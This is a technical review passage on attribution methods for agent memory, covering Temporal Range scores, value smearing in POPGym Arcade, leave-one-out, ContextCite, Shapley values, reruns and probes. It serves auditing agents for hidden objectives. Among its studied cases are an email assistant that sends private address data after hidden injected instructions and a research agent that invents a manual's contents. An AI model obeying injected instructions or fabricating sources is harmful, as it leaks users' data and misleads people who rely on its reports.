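Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report that Temporal Range scales with the true lag in the copy task. The table below gives their scores, with each agent's return (scaled so that 1 is the maximum) in brackets. The second column gives the score a perfect copying agent would get under the formula.

| True lag | Perfect agent | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
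| 1 | 7.7 | 10.6 (0.98) | 8.4 (0.98) | 12.3 (0.44) | 11.1 (0.85) |
| 3 | 11.5 | 12.1 (0.82) | 7.9 (0.95) | 17.3 (0.39) | 13.3 (0.46) |
| 5 | 13.9 | 15.1 (0.46) | 10.5 (0.65) | 17.3 (0.33) | 14.7 (0.39) |
| 10 | 18.4 | 16.6 (0.52) | 12.2 (0.47) | 15.9 (0.41) | 16.7 (0.51) |

When the lag increases tenfold, the scores rise by only 29% to 56%. An agent that needs to look back just one step gets a score of 8.4 to 12.3 steps.

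Much of this comes from the formula. An observation's weight is an average over all later outputs, but the formula always counts the lag from the end of the window, even if the output that used the observation came much earlier. For example, an agent might copy the previous value in a window of four steps. Observation 1 affects one of the three later outputs, so its weight is 1/3. Observation 2 affects one of two, so its weight is 1/2, and observation 3 has a weight of 1. Their lags under the formula are 3, 2 and 1. The score is therefore (1 + 1 + 1) / (1/3 + 1/2 + 1), or about 1.6, although every output depends only on the value one step earlier.

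The error grows with the length of the window. The experimenters list a 32-step window, in which the same agent would score 31 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/31), or about 7.7. For a lag of k, a perfect agent scores (32 − k) / (1/k + … + 1/31).

The paper's appendix contains a proof that a perfect copying agent scores exactly k. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the agent's only nonzero output is at the last step of the window. That is true of the cue agent, but the benchmark requires an answer at every step, so the proof doesn't apply to the experiments. Counting each lag from the output's own step (s − t) instead of from the last step of the window (T − t) would give a perfect copying agent a score of k however often it acted.

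Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also weighted each observation by its largest gradient instead of its average one, and the results support this explanation. On the task with a lag of 1, a perfect agent would then give all 31 earlier observations the same weight, and its score would be the average of the numbers from 1 to 31, which is 16. The reported scores for that task are between 15.5 and 16.0, and most of the scores across all the tasks were between 15 and 18. The researchers attribute this clustering to the largest gradients being similar across tasks, but the way the formula counts lags would produce much of the clustering anyway.

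The explanation doesn't account for all of the GRU's scores. The GRU copied well from three steps back but scored 7.9 instead of 11.5, and it scored 1.9 on CartPole and 4.4 on Stateless CartPole. If an agent's sensitivity to an observation depended only on how long ago it arrived, no score in a 32-step window could be below 7.7. So the GRU's sensitivity must also have varied with the position in the window, unless the software differs from the published formula. The other three networks scored between 9.6 and 12.4 on CartPole, so the paper's claim that scores are small on fully observed tasks is true only of the GRU.

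### Weak agents and slow memories

Many of the agents hadn't learned the copy task, which makes their scores hard to judge. With a lag of 10, the best return was 0.52, while guessing among the four possible values is right a quarter of the time. An agent that usually fails to report the value from ten steps ago may not be looking back that far, in which case 10 isn't its correct score. The GRU's score of 12.2 appears the most accurate at this lag, but its return was only 0.47, and a perfect agent would have scored 18.4.

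Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest that high scores can also come from slow modes, which are parts of some networks' memory state that fade very slowly. An old observation can then keep a small gradient long after it has stopped mattering. Because the formula multiplies each weight by the lag, small gradients at long lags count heavily. Suppose an agent's output has a gradient of 1 with respect to the previous observation and 0.02 with respect to each of the 30 before it. Even if the investigator scores only the final output, which avoids the counting error, the average lag is 6.8 steps. LEM and LinOSS both have slow modes, which could be why they scored about three steps above the perfect agent at a lag of 1.

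An average also doesn't show how the lags are distributed. An agent that relies equally on the observations from 1 and 19 steps ago, and on no others, has an average lag of 10. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues recommend the score as an upper bound on how much history an agent needs. That bound would be too low for this agent, because a window of the latest 11 observations would leave out the one from 19 steps ago.

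### Window ablation

To check the scores against behaviour, the experimenters limited how much history each agent could use. At every step, they erased the memory state and rebuilt it from the latest m observations, with m between 1 and 64. If the return stays high when m is small, the agent doesn't need older observations.

On the copy task, comparing window sizes gives much better answers than the gradients. Copying from k steps back requires k + 1 observations, so the shortest sufficient windows among the sizes tested are 2, 4, 8 and 16. The best window was that size in 12 of the 16 cases and longer in the other four. With a lag of 1, the best windows were 2 to 4 steps, while the Temporal Range scores would suggest 10 to 14. The two measures agree at a lag of 10, where the best window was 16 for every network, but probably by coincidence.

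The results on Repeat First are harder to interpret. Only the first observation matters in this task, so a short window should fail once it no longer includes that observation. Yet the best windows were 1, 8, 16 and 16 steps. Because the returns are normalized, even the best window may have performed poorly. Erasing memory also puts the network in a situation that didn't occur in training, since it normally starts from a blank state only at the beginning of an episode. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this is why some agents did worse on CartPole with a single observation, even though one observation is nearly enough for the task.

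In a further test, they trained larger LEM agents and gave them windows one step longer than the score, rounded up. On the copy task with a lag of 10, an 18-step window gave a return of 0.98, and a 9-step window, which can't contain the right value, gave 0.05. With a lag of 3, a 14-step window gave 0.97 and a 7-step window 0.84, though four observations are enough in principle. So in these cases the score gave a long enough window, but it didn't measure the shortest one that would work. With a lag of 10, the agents also did far better with the 18-step window than with their ordinary memory, which gave a return of 0.56 at the end of training. Differences between training and evaluation could explain part of this gap, but older history may also have been interfering with the agents' decisions.

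If old observations change an agent's actions but not its reward, the return stays the same at every window length, so window ablation that measures only returns misses this effect. An investigator looking for a hidden objective should therefore compare the actions at each window length as well.

### Tasks where the past is useless

*POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025; revised version at ICML 2026 as *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade*) contains ten small video games, each in a fully observable and a partially observable version. The two versions have the same rules, actions and screen format, and differ only in what the screen shows. In Battleship, for example, the full version shows the result of every earlier shot, while the partial version shows only the result for the square under the cursor. An agent needs memory to play the partial version well, but it doesn't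 need any history in the full version, because the best action depends only on the present screen.

The experimenters tested seven memory models: a GRU, a simplified GRU (MinGRU), a linear recurrent unit (LRU), a transformer, a linear transformer, a gated delta network, and a test-time training model, which stores the past by updating a set of weights as it runs. Each agent had a direct connection that bypassed its memory, so it could learn to ignore the past. Averaged over the full versions, all seven models earned less than a network with no memory.

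To see which observations the agents responded to, Wang and colleagues used Q-values, which are an agent's estimates of the future reward from each possible action. For the last step of a recorded episode, they computed the gradient of every Q-value with respect to every pixel of each frame oₜ, and added up the absolute values:

z(t) = Σₐ ‖∂Q(a)/∂oₜ‖₁

The recall density is each frame's share of the total:

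δ(t) = z(t) / Σᵢ z(i)

They then rescaled time to run from 0 to 1 in every episode and averaged the densities. This measure uses only the output at the end of the episode, so it avoids Temporal Range's counting error. But rescaling time blurs events that happen at different points in different episodes. The shares always sum to 1, so they show how an agent's sensitivity is divided among the frames, not how large it is.

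In the full versions of all the games, frames from the first two-thirds of the episode significantly influenced the Q-values. Wang and colleagues call this value smearing. It occurred even when the old frames held no useful information, as with an empty board, and despite the direct connection around the memory.

Some sensitivity to history could be legitimate. If an agent's later actions depend on its past, its future reward does too, and an accurate estimate of that reward should take the past into account. But when an LRU agent was trained on CartPole to predict only the immediate reward, its estimates still depended on earlier observations, even though that reward depends only on the current state and action in the fully observable version. The agent's later behaviour therefore can't fully explain its sensitivity to history.

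Another concern is that an old frame can change the value estimates without changing the agent's choice, for example by raising the Q-values of all actions equally. For agents trained with PPO, which learns action probabilities directly, the experimenters therefore computed gradients of the policy's outputs instead, and found the same pattern.

An agent can memorize noise and still extract state, although the project page for *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade* describes smearing as a sign that agents memorize noise "rather than extracting state". The LRU agent earned 0.99 out of a possible 1 on the easy full version of CartPole, so it must have extracted what it needed from the screen, even though it also responded to useless history.

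### Corrupting the past

The gradients could still have been misleading, so the experimenters also recorded episodes from trained agents, added noise to a single past frame, and ran the networks again on the altered recordings. All later frames stayed the same, so this measured the direct effect of the noise. They subtracted the average Q-value from each action's value, which removes any change that affects all actions equally, and also checked which action had the highest value.

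One noisy frame could change the agent's preferred action. In CartPole, this happened even when the noise came 50 or 100 steps before the decision. The experimenters call this recurrent state contamination, because the effect of the frame stays in the memory state. Noise in an old frame also changed the outputs of a linear transformer and of agents trained with other algorithms.

A noisy frame might change the Q-values because the part of the network that processes images was never trained on anything like it. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues shuffled the first few frames of an episode, so that each frame was normal and only the order was unusual. The Q-values still changed a lot in Battleship and Minesweeper with an LRU, and in CartPole with a transformer. These experiments show that useless history can affect decisions, but they don't measure how often it does in ordinary play. Wang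 and colleagues also say they haven't proved that smearing is what lowers the agents' returns, and they didn't test language models.

*Temporal Range* and *POPGym Arcade* both compare an agent's sensitivity with what its task requires. The noise and shuffling experiments show that when gradients point to an old frame that has no bearing on the task, the agent may really depend on that frame, so a mismatch is not necessarily a measurement error. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026), which studies teams of learning agents, distinguishes beneficial memory, which helps agents earn more reward, from active memory, which influences their decisions. In the full versions of these games, memory was active but not beneficial.

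One reason may be that networks keep old observations by default. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) gave agents recurrent networks with frozen random weights and trained only the layers around them. On a task much like the cue agent's, agents with a frozen LRU always answered correctly at delays of up to 256 steps, and those with a frozen GRU at delays of up to 128. If memory holds past observations without any training, the trained layers can come to depend on those that happened to correlate with reward.

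Agents trained on simple games act on old, irrelevant observations by accident, so this behaviour is weaker evidence of a hidden objective than it may seem. Because the reliance is real whether it is accidental or serves a hidden objective, an investigator has to find out whether it pushes behaviour consistently toward some outcome.

### Small changes and large ones

Temporal Range and recall density both use gradients at the recorded history, so they can miss reliance on an observation when the network saturates. The LSTM in the Temporal Range study solved Repeat First perfectly, which it could only do by relying on the first value. In a 32-step window that starts with the episode, an agent that used only that value would have a Temporal Range of 31, but the LSTM's was 12.5. The window may have started later in the episode, or the network may have latched the first value in a saturated state,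 which would make the gradient nearly vanish. In either case, replacing the first value would have changed the LSTM's answers.

A gradient can also overstate how much a decision relies on an observation. Suppose an agent always takes the action with the higher score, and its scores are 5 for left and 1 for right. If an old frame has a gradient of 0.3 on the score for left, changing that frame by one unit would move the score to about 5.3 or 4.7. The agent would still turn left, even if that gradient were the largest in the episode.

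Adding noise to a frame is a large change, so it can reveal effects that gradients miss. But the agent would not normally see a noisy frame, so its response may be weak evidence of what it would have done if the frame had shown a different, ordinary scene. Testing this requires replacing the old observation with another that the agent could have received.

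## Removing or replacing past observations

If an agent's memory is text in a context window, an investigator can easily change an old observation by editing the transcript and running the model on it again. Most methods use the simplest edit, deletion. For example, suppose the cue agent is a language model whose transcript records each observation as a line of text, and that it guesses between left and right when the line it needs is missing.

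### Leave-one-out scores

Leave-one-out attribution deletes one piece of the transcript at a time and measures how much less probable the recorded action becomes. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score this way, here in slightly altered notation:

score(sᵢ) = log p(a | H) − log p(a | H without sᵢ)

H is the transcript up to the decision, sᵢ is one piece of it, and a is the recorded action. With logarithms to base 2, a score of 1 bit means that deleting the piece halves the action's probability. One forward pass gives the probability of any action the investigator supplies, so the model doesn't have to generate anything.

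Deleting the cue's line lowers the probability of the cue agent's turn from 1 to 0.5, so the cue scores 1 bit. Deleting the lamp's line leaves the probability at 1, so the lamp scores 0. Intervention removes the confounding because the investigator decides whether the lamp's line is present and leaves the cue's line alone. The cue can then no longer make the lamp and the turn vary together.

Leave-one-out takes n + 1 forward passes for a transcript with n pieces, which is a lot of compute for a large model and a long history. Liu and colleagues reduce it in three ways. They reuse the computation for the text before each deletion, which saves about half the work without changing the scores. They delete whole paragraphs first and test single sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. They also compute the scores with a smaller model from the same family. In question-answering tests with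 models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, combinations of these shortcuts were sometimes more than 300 times faster than full leave-one-out, and they approximated its scores better than earlier methods did.

The last two shortcuts are risky for agents. Testing paragraphs first assumes that a paragraph's score is roughly the sum of its sentences' scores. The correlation between the two was 0.97 in the question-answering data, but a paragraph that gives the same fact twice can have a high score even though each sentence scores 0. If an agent learned an unusual habit in training, a smaller related model that didn't go through that training may not share it.

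### Random deletions and cheaper estimates

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many pieces of the context at once. Each piece has a 50% chance of staying. For each reduced context, they compute the probability p that the model assigns to its original response and convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). They then use LASSO to fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from which pieces are present. LASSO sets most of the weights to 0, and the remaining weights are the attribution scores.

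This takes little compute because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would take 99 passes. On three datasets and two small models, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. In tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model retrieves, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time.

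Whenever a transformer produces a new token (a word or part of a word), each of its attention heads assigns weights to the earlier tokens. These weights look like attribution scores. Averaging them over all heads worked well for one of the ContextCite models and badly for the other. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) instead learns one coefficient per head, chosen so that the attention weights, scaled by these coefficients, predict the results of random deletions.

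Learning the coefficients takes 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, or about 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, so the method uses less total compute than ContextCite with 32 deletions after roughly 2,000 responses. It was about as accurate as fitting each response separately with many deletions, even when the coefficients came from a generic dataset. But coefficients learned from ordinary text may give little weight to heads that matter only in rare situations, which is a drawback when an investigator is looking for unusual behaviour.

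*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method whose number of model evaluations doesn't depend on the length of the context. The method gives each piece of the context a variable that ranges from fully visible to fully hidden, and approximates the effect of hiding the piece with a Taylor series built from derivatives at the intact context. It estimates the higher-order terms for all the pieces at once by taking derivatives in random directions. For an error of about ε, it needs on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε evaluations, so halving the error slightly more than doubles their number. Each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary pass because it includes higher derivatives.

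The guarantee assumes that the higher terms of the series shrink quickly, which may not hold for a model whose output changes abruptly as text is removed. The evidence so far comes from one 12-paragraph prompt and a billion-parameter model. The experimenters tested the paragraph containing the answer by ordinary deletion and used sketching only for the other 11. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledge that deleting each paragraph in turn may be faster at this size.

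### Revealing the history piece by piece

These methods treat the context as a collection of passages, but an agent's history has an order. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, use that order. They divide the history into messages, thoughts, tool results and retrieved memories, C₁, C₂ and so on, and reveal them to the model one at a time. Each piece scores the rise in the log-probability of the final action when it appears:

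gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

They then score each sentence in the highest-scoring pieces with two tests, which Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, had used to train models to cite their sources. Probability drop measures how much the action's log-probability falls without the sentence, so it tests whether the sentence is necessary. Probability hold compares the log-probability given the sentence alone with that given the full text, which tests whether the sentence is sufficient. When the two are added, the terms for the full text cancel:

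drop + hold = log p(a | sentence alone) − log p(a | everything except the sentence)

Qian and colleagues tried this on eight trajectories from agents running on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They designed seven of the cases and took the other from a public benchmark. Four show acceptable behaviour and four show undesirable behaviour.

| Agent's action | Highest-scoring piece of history |
|---|---|
| A frugal spending adviser recommends a $1,000 chair | The user's report that an expensive laptop had paid off |
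| A delivery agent moves a parcel from the front door to the garage | The memory entries for heavy rain and high risk |
| A fitness coach recommends gentle exercise | Its own earlier reply about the user's knee injury |
| An email assistant sends private address data to an outsider | An email containing hidden instructions |
| An assistant answers two questions about a document | The user's questions, followed by the document |
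| A web searcher wrongly answers "Belarus" | The first search results, which included a Belarusian title |
| A researcher invents the contents of a training manual | The user's own request, not any search result |
| An assistant adds up the costs in a file | The contents of the file |

The spending adviser is the clearest example of an old observation changing later behaviour. It had instructions to favour extreme frugality. Earlier in the conversation, it had suggested cheaper alternatives to a gaming laptop, but the user bought the laptop anyway and reported a month later that it had helped them earn $800. When the user asked about the chair, the adviser recommended it. The sentence about the $800 scored highest in the user's report. The adviser's next response, in which it retrieved this experience and reconsidered its values, also scored highly.

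Qian and colleagues conclude that a single success drove the recommendation and that the agent overgeneralized from it. The scores support the first claim, though a more direct test would be to change the report so that the laptop lost money and rerun the conversation from there. One conversation can't show how often the adviser overgeneralizes.

To compare the methods, the experimenters had five people mark the sentences they thought contributed most to each action, and kept only the sentences all five marked. Drop-and-hold ranked a marked sentence first in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so they probably come from 16 scored pieces, which would make the gap only two pieces. The comparison also measures agreement with human readers, who could be wrong about what the model used.

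Revealing pieces in order also means measuring the probability of the final action at points where the agent would normally do something else. For example, after the user's first message, the email assistant would look up an email, so sending one is improbable. A later piece can raise the probability of sending just because it makes sending the natural next step, even if it didn't influence what the assistant sent.

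### Copies and combinations

The variants of the cue agent show where each method fails. The table gives scores in bits for the agent's actual turn, with the rest of the transcript unchanged. The last column shows Shapley values, which average a piece's contribution over every order in which the pieces could be added.

| Version | Piece | Leave-one-out | Revealing in order | Drop plus hold | Shapley value |
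|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Cue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same cue twice | First copy | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| | Second copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Exclusive-or | First cue | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| | Second cue | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Note | Cue | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| | Note | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the transcript contains the same cue twice, leave-one-out misses both copies, and revealing the history in order gives all the credit to the first. In the exclusive-or variant, the agent can only guess if it has just one cue. Revealing the history in order therefore gives all the credit to the second cue, although the turn relies on both equally. Drop-and-hold gives each cue a score of 0 in both variants, which still ranks the cues above an irrelevant line. That line scores −1 because the agent can only guess when it has the line alone.

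Shapley values divide the credit equally in both variants. In a similar example from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents independently produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Leave-one-out gives each agent 0 because the other two still have the answer, while the Shapley value gives each 14/3.

The drawback is the amount of computation, since an exact calculation with 20 pieces has to consider more than a million combinations. *TracLLM* (2025) describes the usual shortcut, which adds the pieces in a limited number of random orders. For a history of 40 pieces, 100 random orders take about 4,000 forward passes, compared with 41 for leave-one-out. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) reports that leave-one-out is a reasonable choice when computation is limited but is less accurate and less robust.

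*TokenShapley* (2025) avoids most of the computation by substituting a nearest-neighbour model, for which exact Shapley values are much easier to compute. But its scores then describe the substitute rather than the original model. In a later comparison on a question-answering dataset with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its scores had a correlation of 0.12 with the measured effects of random deletions, compared with 0.87 for ContextCite.

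Researchers disagree about how to treat repeated observations. *Semantic Cooperative Games* argues that identical contributors should get equal credit, while *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) treats splitting credit among copies as a flaw. Splitting can hide an important observation. If ten lines repeat an instruction and any one of them is enough, each line's Shapley value is a tenth of a bit. A linear fit to random deletions gives each line only 1/512 of a bit, because the chance that all nine other copies are missing is 1 in 512. Each line could then fall below ContextCite's threshold for a nonzero weight.

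Equal division also gives the same answer when two pieces are copies and when the decision depends on their exclusive-or, although the agent needs only one piece in the first case and both in the second. Deleting each piece alone and then both together would distinguish the two cases. Testing every pair in a history of 40 pieces takes 780 more passes, so an investigator might first group lines with similar wording and delete each group as a unit.

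### Several questions about one action

An action can depend on different observations for different reasons. When an airline's agent cancels a reservation, the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation may explain why it cancels, while the customer's first message explains which reservation it chooses. A single ranking of the observations mixes these reasons together. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from a specific question about the action.

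The benchmark A³Bench contains 1,396 questions about recorded runs from simulated customer service and a test of prompt injection. The questions ask which policy an action followed, where a value came from, how an earlier failure led to a later action, or what led to an unsafe action. Each question has one correct source. GPT-5.6 drafted the labels and people checked them.

The method uses a small open model in place of the agent. The small model compares the recorded action with an alternative that leaves out the detail in question, such as going ahead without committing to a particular reservation number. The method then ranks the sources by the gradient of the model's preference for the recorded action, weighted by each token's similarity to the question. The next table shows how often each method ranked the correct source first on 1,041 test questions, using three small models.

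| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B | Passes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 42.4% | 37.6% | 36.9% | 64 forward |
| Leave-one-out | 45.2% | 32.5% | 34.3% | 41 forward |
| Revealing in order | 25.9% | 0.1% | 6.5% | 41 forward |
| New method | 37.8% | 57.3% | 53.5% | 2 forward, 1 backward |

The older methods received the action but not the question, so part of the new method's advantage comes from having more information. Even so, with Qwen the new method ranked fewer correct sources first than leave-one-out did, though it placed more in the top three. Revealing in order did worst. With Granite, it ranked the correct source first in 0.1% of cases but in the top three in 41.9%, which suggests that some other step nearly always ranked first.

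A system combining all three small models found the correct source for 64.5% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models asked directly, found 60.4%. The combined system did well on unsafe actions (94.8%) and policies (85.9%), but poorly on failures (41.6%) and on where values came from (36.5%, compared with 67.7% for Claude). In 73.3% of its errors on values, it chose a later copy of the value instead of the step that first supplied it. For example, it traced a ZIP code to step 17, where the agent had reused it, though the code first appeared in a tool result at step 12.

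Liu and colleagues define the correct source by what is visible in the transcript, not by what caused the acting model's output internally. The small models that best reproduced the acting model's actions weren't always the best at finding sources. This makes sense if the task is to follow information through a text, which a careful reader could also do. Defining sources this way also means that a high score on A³Bench doesn't show that a method can find an agent's reliance on something a reader wouldn't expect, which an investigation of a hidden objective would require.

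### Fixed transcript or rerun

Deleting or revealing pieces of a recorded transcript leaves the rest unchanged, so it measures direct effects. That is why the cue scores 0 in the note variant. To measure the cue's total effect, which is 1, the investigator must go back to step 1, change the cue and let the agent write a new note.

When the spending adviser brought up the laptop again, it wrote something like a note. A fixed transcript is the right choice for finding out what the final step used, such as whether an address in an email came from the user or from an injected instruction. To find out whether the agent would have acted differently if it had never made the observation, we need a rerun.

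*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies reruns to agents that search in several steps. The experimenters delete one of the ten documents that a search returned and let the agent continue from there. They repeat this for every document at every search step. As the paper's subtitle states, a document's usefulness on its own doesn't predict its causal usefulness in the whole search. For instance, a document that doesn't contain the answer may still supply the name that the agent needs for its next search.

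Reruns are harder to interpret if the agent makes random choices, because two runs can end differently even when nothing has changed. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) warns that one pair of random continuations doesn't establish an action's causal contribution. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore runs each changed version many times. It also notes that redrawing one step redraws all the random steps after it, so the difference between two runs may come from a later step.

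*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a placebo to control for the effects of restarting and the agent's chance of recovering by itself. It replays the recorded actions up to the chosen step and checks that every observation comes back exactly the same. From that point, it runs five continuations with the agent's next action replaced and five with the original action as the placebo, then compares their success rates. The same design would work for a changed observation. However, five runs of each kind can detect only large effects in a single case. If both kinds succeed about half the time, the standard error of the difference is 32 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 would take about 200 runs of each kind.

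Reusing random numbers can reduce this noise. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) saves the random numbers that determined each of the agent's word choices, edits the prompt, and generates the text again with the same numbers. The agent then makes the same choices wherever the edit doesn't affect their probabilities. The benefit probably fades once the two texts differ in length, because the saved numbers then apply to unrelated words.

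Reruns also diverge from the original run. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the option that a web agent had chosen and ran the agent again. One step later, the agent chose the same action in both runs in only 28.1% of pairs, and the pages it was on shared about half their words. An investigator can still compare the outcomes, but can't meaningfully compare step 8 of one run with step 8 of the other. The outcome therefore has to be something that both runs can reach, such as the agent issuing a refund at any step.

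Scoring a fixed transcript with 40 observations takes 41 forward passes and needs no environment. Rerunning the agent five times from each observation, plus five placebo runs per observation, takes 400 partial episodes, each with many model and tool calls. Reruns also require an environment that the investigator can restore, which rules out real customers and payments. But reruns need only the agent's actions, whereas fixed-transcript scores need the probability of a given text, which companies that offer models only through an API often don't provide. A sensible compromise is to use fixed-transcript scores to pick a few candidates and rerun only those. The candidates should include the observations that the agent's notes refer to, even if those observations score 0.

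### What to put in place of the removed text

ContextCite removes the words entirely. Another option is to replace them with a placeholder such as "[removed]". Liaw and colleagues hide the text from the model's attention, so the remaining words keep their original positions. All three methods can leave a transcript that the agent would never encounter, such as a tool call with no result or a reply to a question that nobody asked. The agent's action may then change partly because the transcript is strange. In the web-agent study, removing the chosen option led the agent in 38% of cases to name a page element that didn't exist.

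Replacing an observation with a realistic alternative avoids some of these problems and shows more specifically how the agent uses the observation. Deleting a left cue lowers the probability of the recorded turn from 1 to 0.5, which shows that the agent needs the cue. Replacing it with a right cue lowers the probability to 0, which shows that the agent follows the cue. For the spending adviser, an investigator could replace the report of a profit with a report of a loss of similar length and tone.

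In a fixed transcript, a replacement can contradict the text that follows. If the user now reports a loss but the adviser's next message still praises the purchase, the result depends on which message the model relies on. The investigator can remove the contradiction by changing every later mention too, but that changes several things at once. A rerun avoids this problem because the agent writes the later messages itself.

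### What the model already knows

Deleting a fact from the context doesn't delete it from the model's weights. If a model learned in training that water boils at 100°C at sea level, a document that says so will score close to 0, because the model can still use the fact after the investigator removes the document.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (July 2026), Trinh, Zhu and Szyller tested this by training three models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts, which added knowledge to the weights, and comparing the attribution scores before and after. Their dataset has 1,987 questions, each with six context passages, three from the collection and three from texts not used in this training. They tested the attribution methods ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley.

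After the training, scores fell for the three methods that use the probability of the response, but changed little for TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal representations. The rankings changed under all four methods. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to identify which passages the model had learned in training. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

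Trinh and colleagues count the lower scores as a failure, because they think a passage that supports the answer should get credit even if the model's weights already contain the same information. For measuring reliance, a low score is correct, since the answer would have been the same without the passage. But a score near 0 could mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that its information was already in the weights. Running the model without any of the passages helps separate these cases, because an answer that stays the same must come from the weights or the question.

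An agent's decisions can also come from its training, which matters more for general rules than for facts about a particular user, such as an address. For example, an agent may avoid deleting files because of an instruction at the start of the conversation or because of its training. If the preference comes entirely from training, there is no past observation for these methods to find.

### Situations that the test didn't include

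Removing or replacing an observation shows its effect only in the situations the investigator tested. Suppose a customer-service agent reads an instruction about refunds and uses it only when a customer asks for one. Deleting the instruction from a conversation about delivery times gives a score of 0, which is correct for that conversation but doesn't show whether the agent will rely on the instruction when the next customer wants a refund. Confounding doesn't cause this limitation, and measuring the same conversation more precisely wouldn't remove it.

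Testing many conversations helps if they include some where the agent relies on the observation. If that happens in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them, and it takes a sample of about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%. Sampling past conversations won't find reliance that appears only under conditions that haven't occurred yet, so the investigator has to construct those conditions.

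## Reading and editing the memory state

Replacing an old observation shows whether a decision relies on it, but not where the agent kept the information in between. An investigator with access to the agent's internals can look for that information in the memory state. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) draws the 128 numbers in a game-playing agent's hidden state as a heat map with one column per time step, so analysts can see which numbers change when, for example, an item comes into view. An investigator still needs a probe to find out what the numbers stand for, and has to edit them to find out whether the agent uses them.

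### Probes

To build a probe for the cue agent, the investigator runs many episodes, records the hidden state at step 5, and labels each recording with that episode's cue. The investigator then trains a simple model, usually linear, to predict the cue from the hidden state, and tests it on new episodes. If its predictions are nearly always right, the hidden state at step 5 contains the cue. Repeating this at every step shows how long the hidden state retains the cue.

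Confounding affects probes too. A probe trained to predict the lamp would be right 90% of the time even if the agent had stored nothing about the lamp, because the probe could use the stored cue to predict the same side. If the investigator sets the lamp at random, the probe's accuracy falls to 50% unless the state contains the lamp itself. Even perfect accuracy on a randomized lamp shows only that the agent stored the lamp, which it may not use in its decisions.

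A probe should be simple because a powerful one can compute things that the agent hasn't. If the exclusive-or agent stores its two cues in separate units, a linear probe can't read whether they differ, but a small neural network can work it out by comparing them.

The raw numbers in a memory state can also mislead, because a state that looks empty may only need the right transformation to show its contents. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, a selective state-space model, and found that ten sentences on unrelated topics produced state vectors whose first eight numbers differed only in the fourth decimal place. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) trained small Mamba models to recall pairs of items. Their hidden states had no clear pattern until the experimenters projected them onto the model's vocabulary, which revealed a table of the stored pairs.

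### Beliefs or values

In *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested whether recurrent agents come to store belief states. They trained five kinds of recurrent network to estimate future reward in several tasks, including a T-maze with a corridor of length 50. During training, they estimated the mutual information between the hidden states and the correct beliefs. In the T-maze, this information rose with the agents' returns (correlation 0.82), and no network with less than 5 bits of it reached the maximum return. In tasks with added irrelevant variables, information about those variables fell during training.

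At most 1 of the 5 bits can be about the cue. A belief in this maze also covers the agent's position, which can account for up to 5.7 bits because there are 51 corridor squares. A network could therefore exceed 5 bits without remembering the cue. Mutual information also counts information in forms that the agent's output layer can't read.

A belief is enough to act optimally, but it may contain more than the agent needs. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that a policy's memory only has to hold the gradient of value, which is how much the expected future cost would change if each part of the world's state were slightly different. For a robot near a wall, a belief would give the probability of each possible distance, whereas the value gradient would give how much the expected future cost would change if the robot were slightly closer. The argument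 comes from control theory, where this gradient is called the co-state, and applies to continuous control problems in which the value changes smoothly.

To test it, Leeftink and colleagues trained six kinds of recurrent network to steady a simulated oscillating system from partial measurements, then fitted a linear probe to predict the optimal value gradient from the hidden state. A linear probe on the system's true state could already explain 87% of the variation in the gradient, so a hidden state had to exceed that to show that it held more than an estimate of the state. After ordinary training on reward, only a state-space cell called S6 clearly did, at 91%. A GRU reached 87% and an LSTM 73%. An extra training objective that pushed the hidden state toward the gradient raised the GRU to 95% and put all but one of the networks clearly above what a linear probe on the true state could explain.

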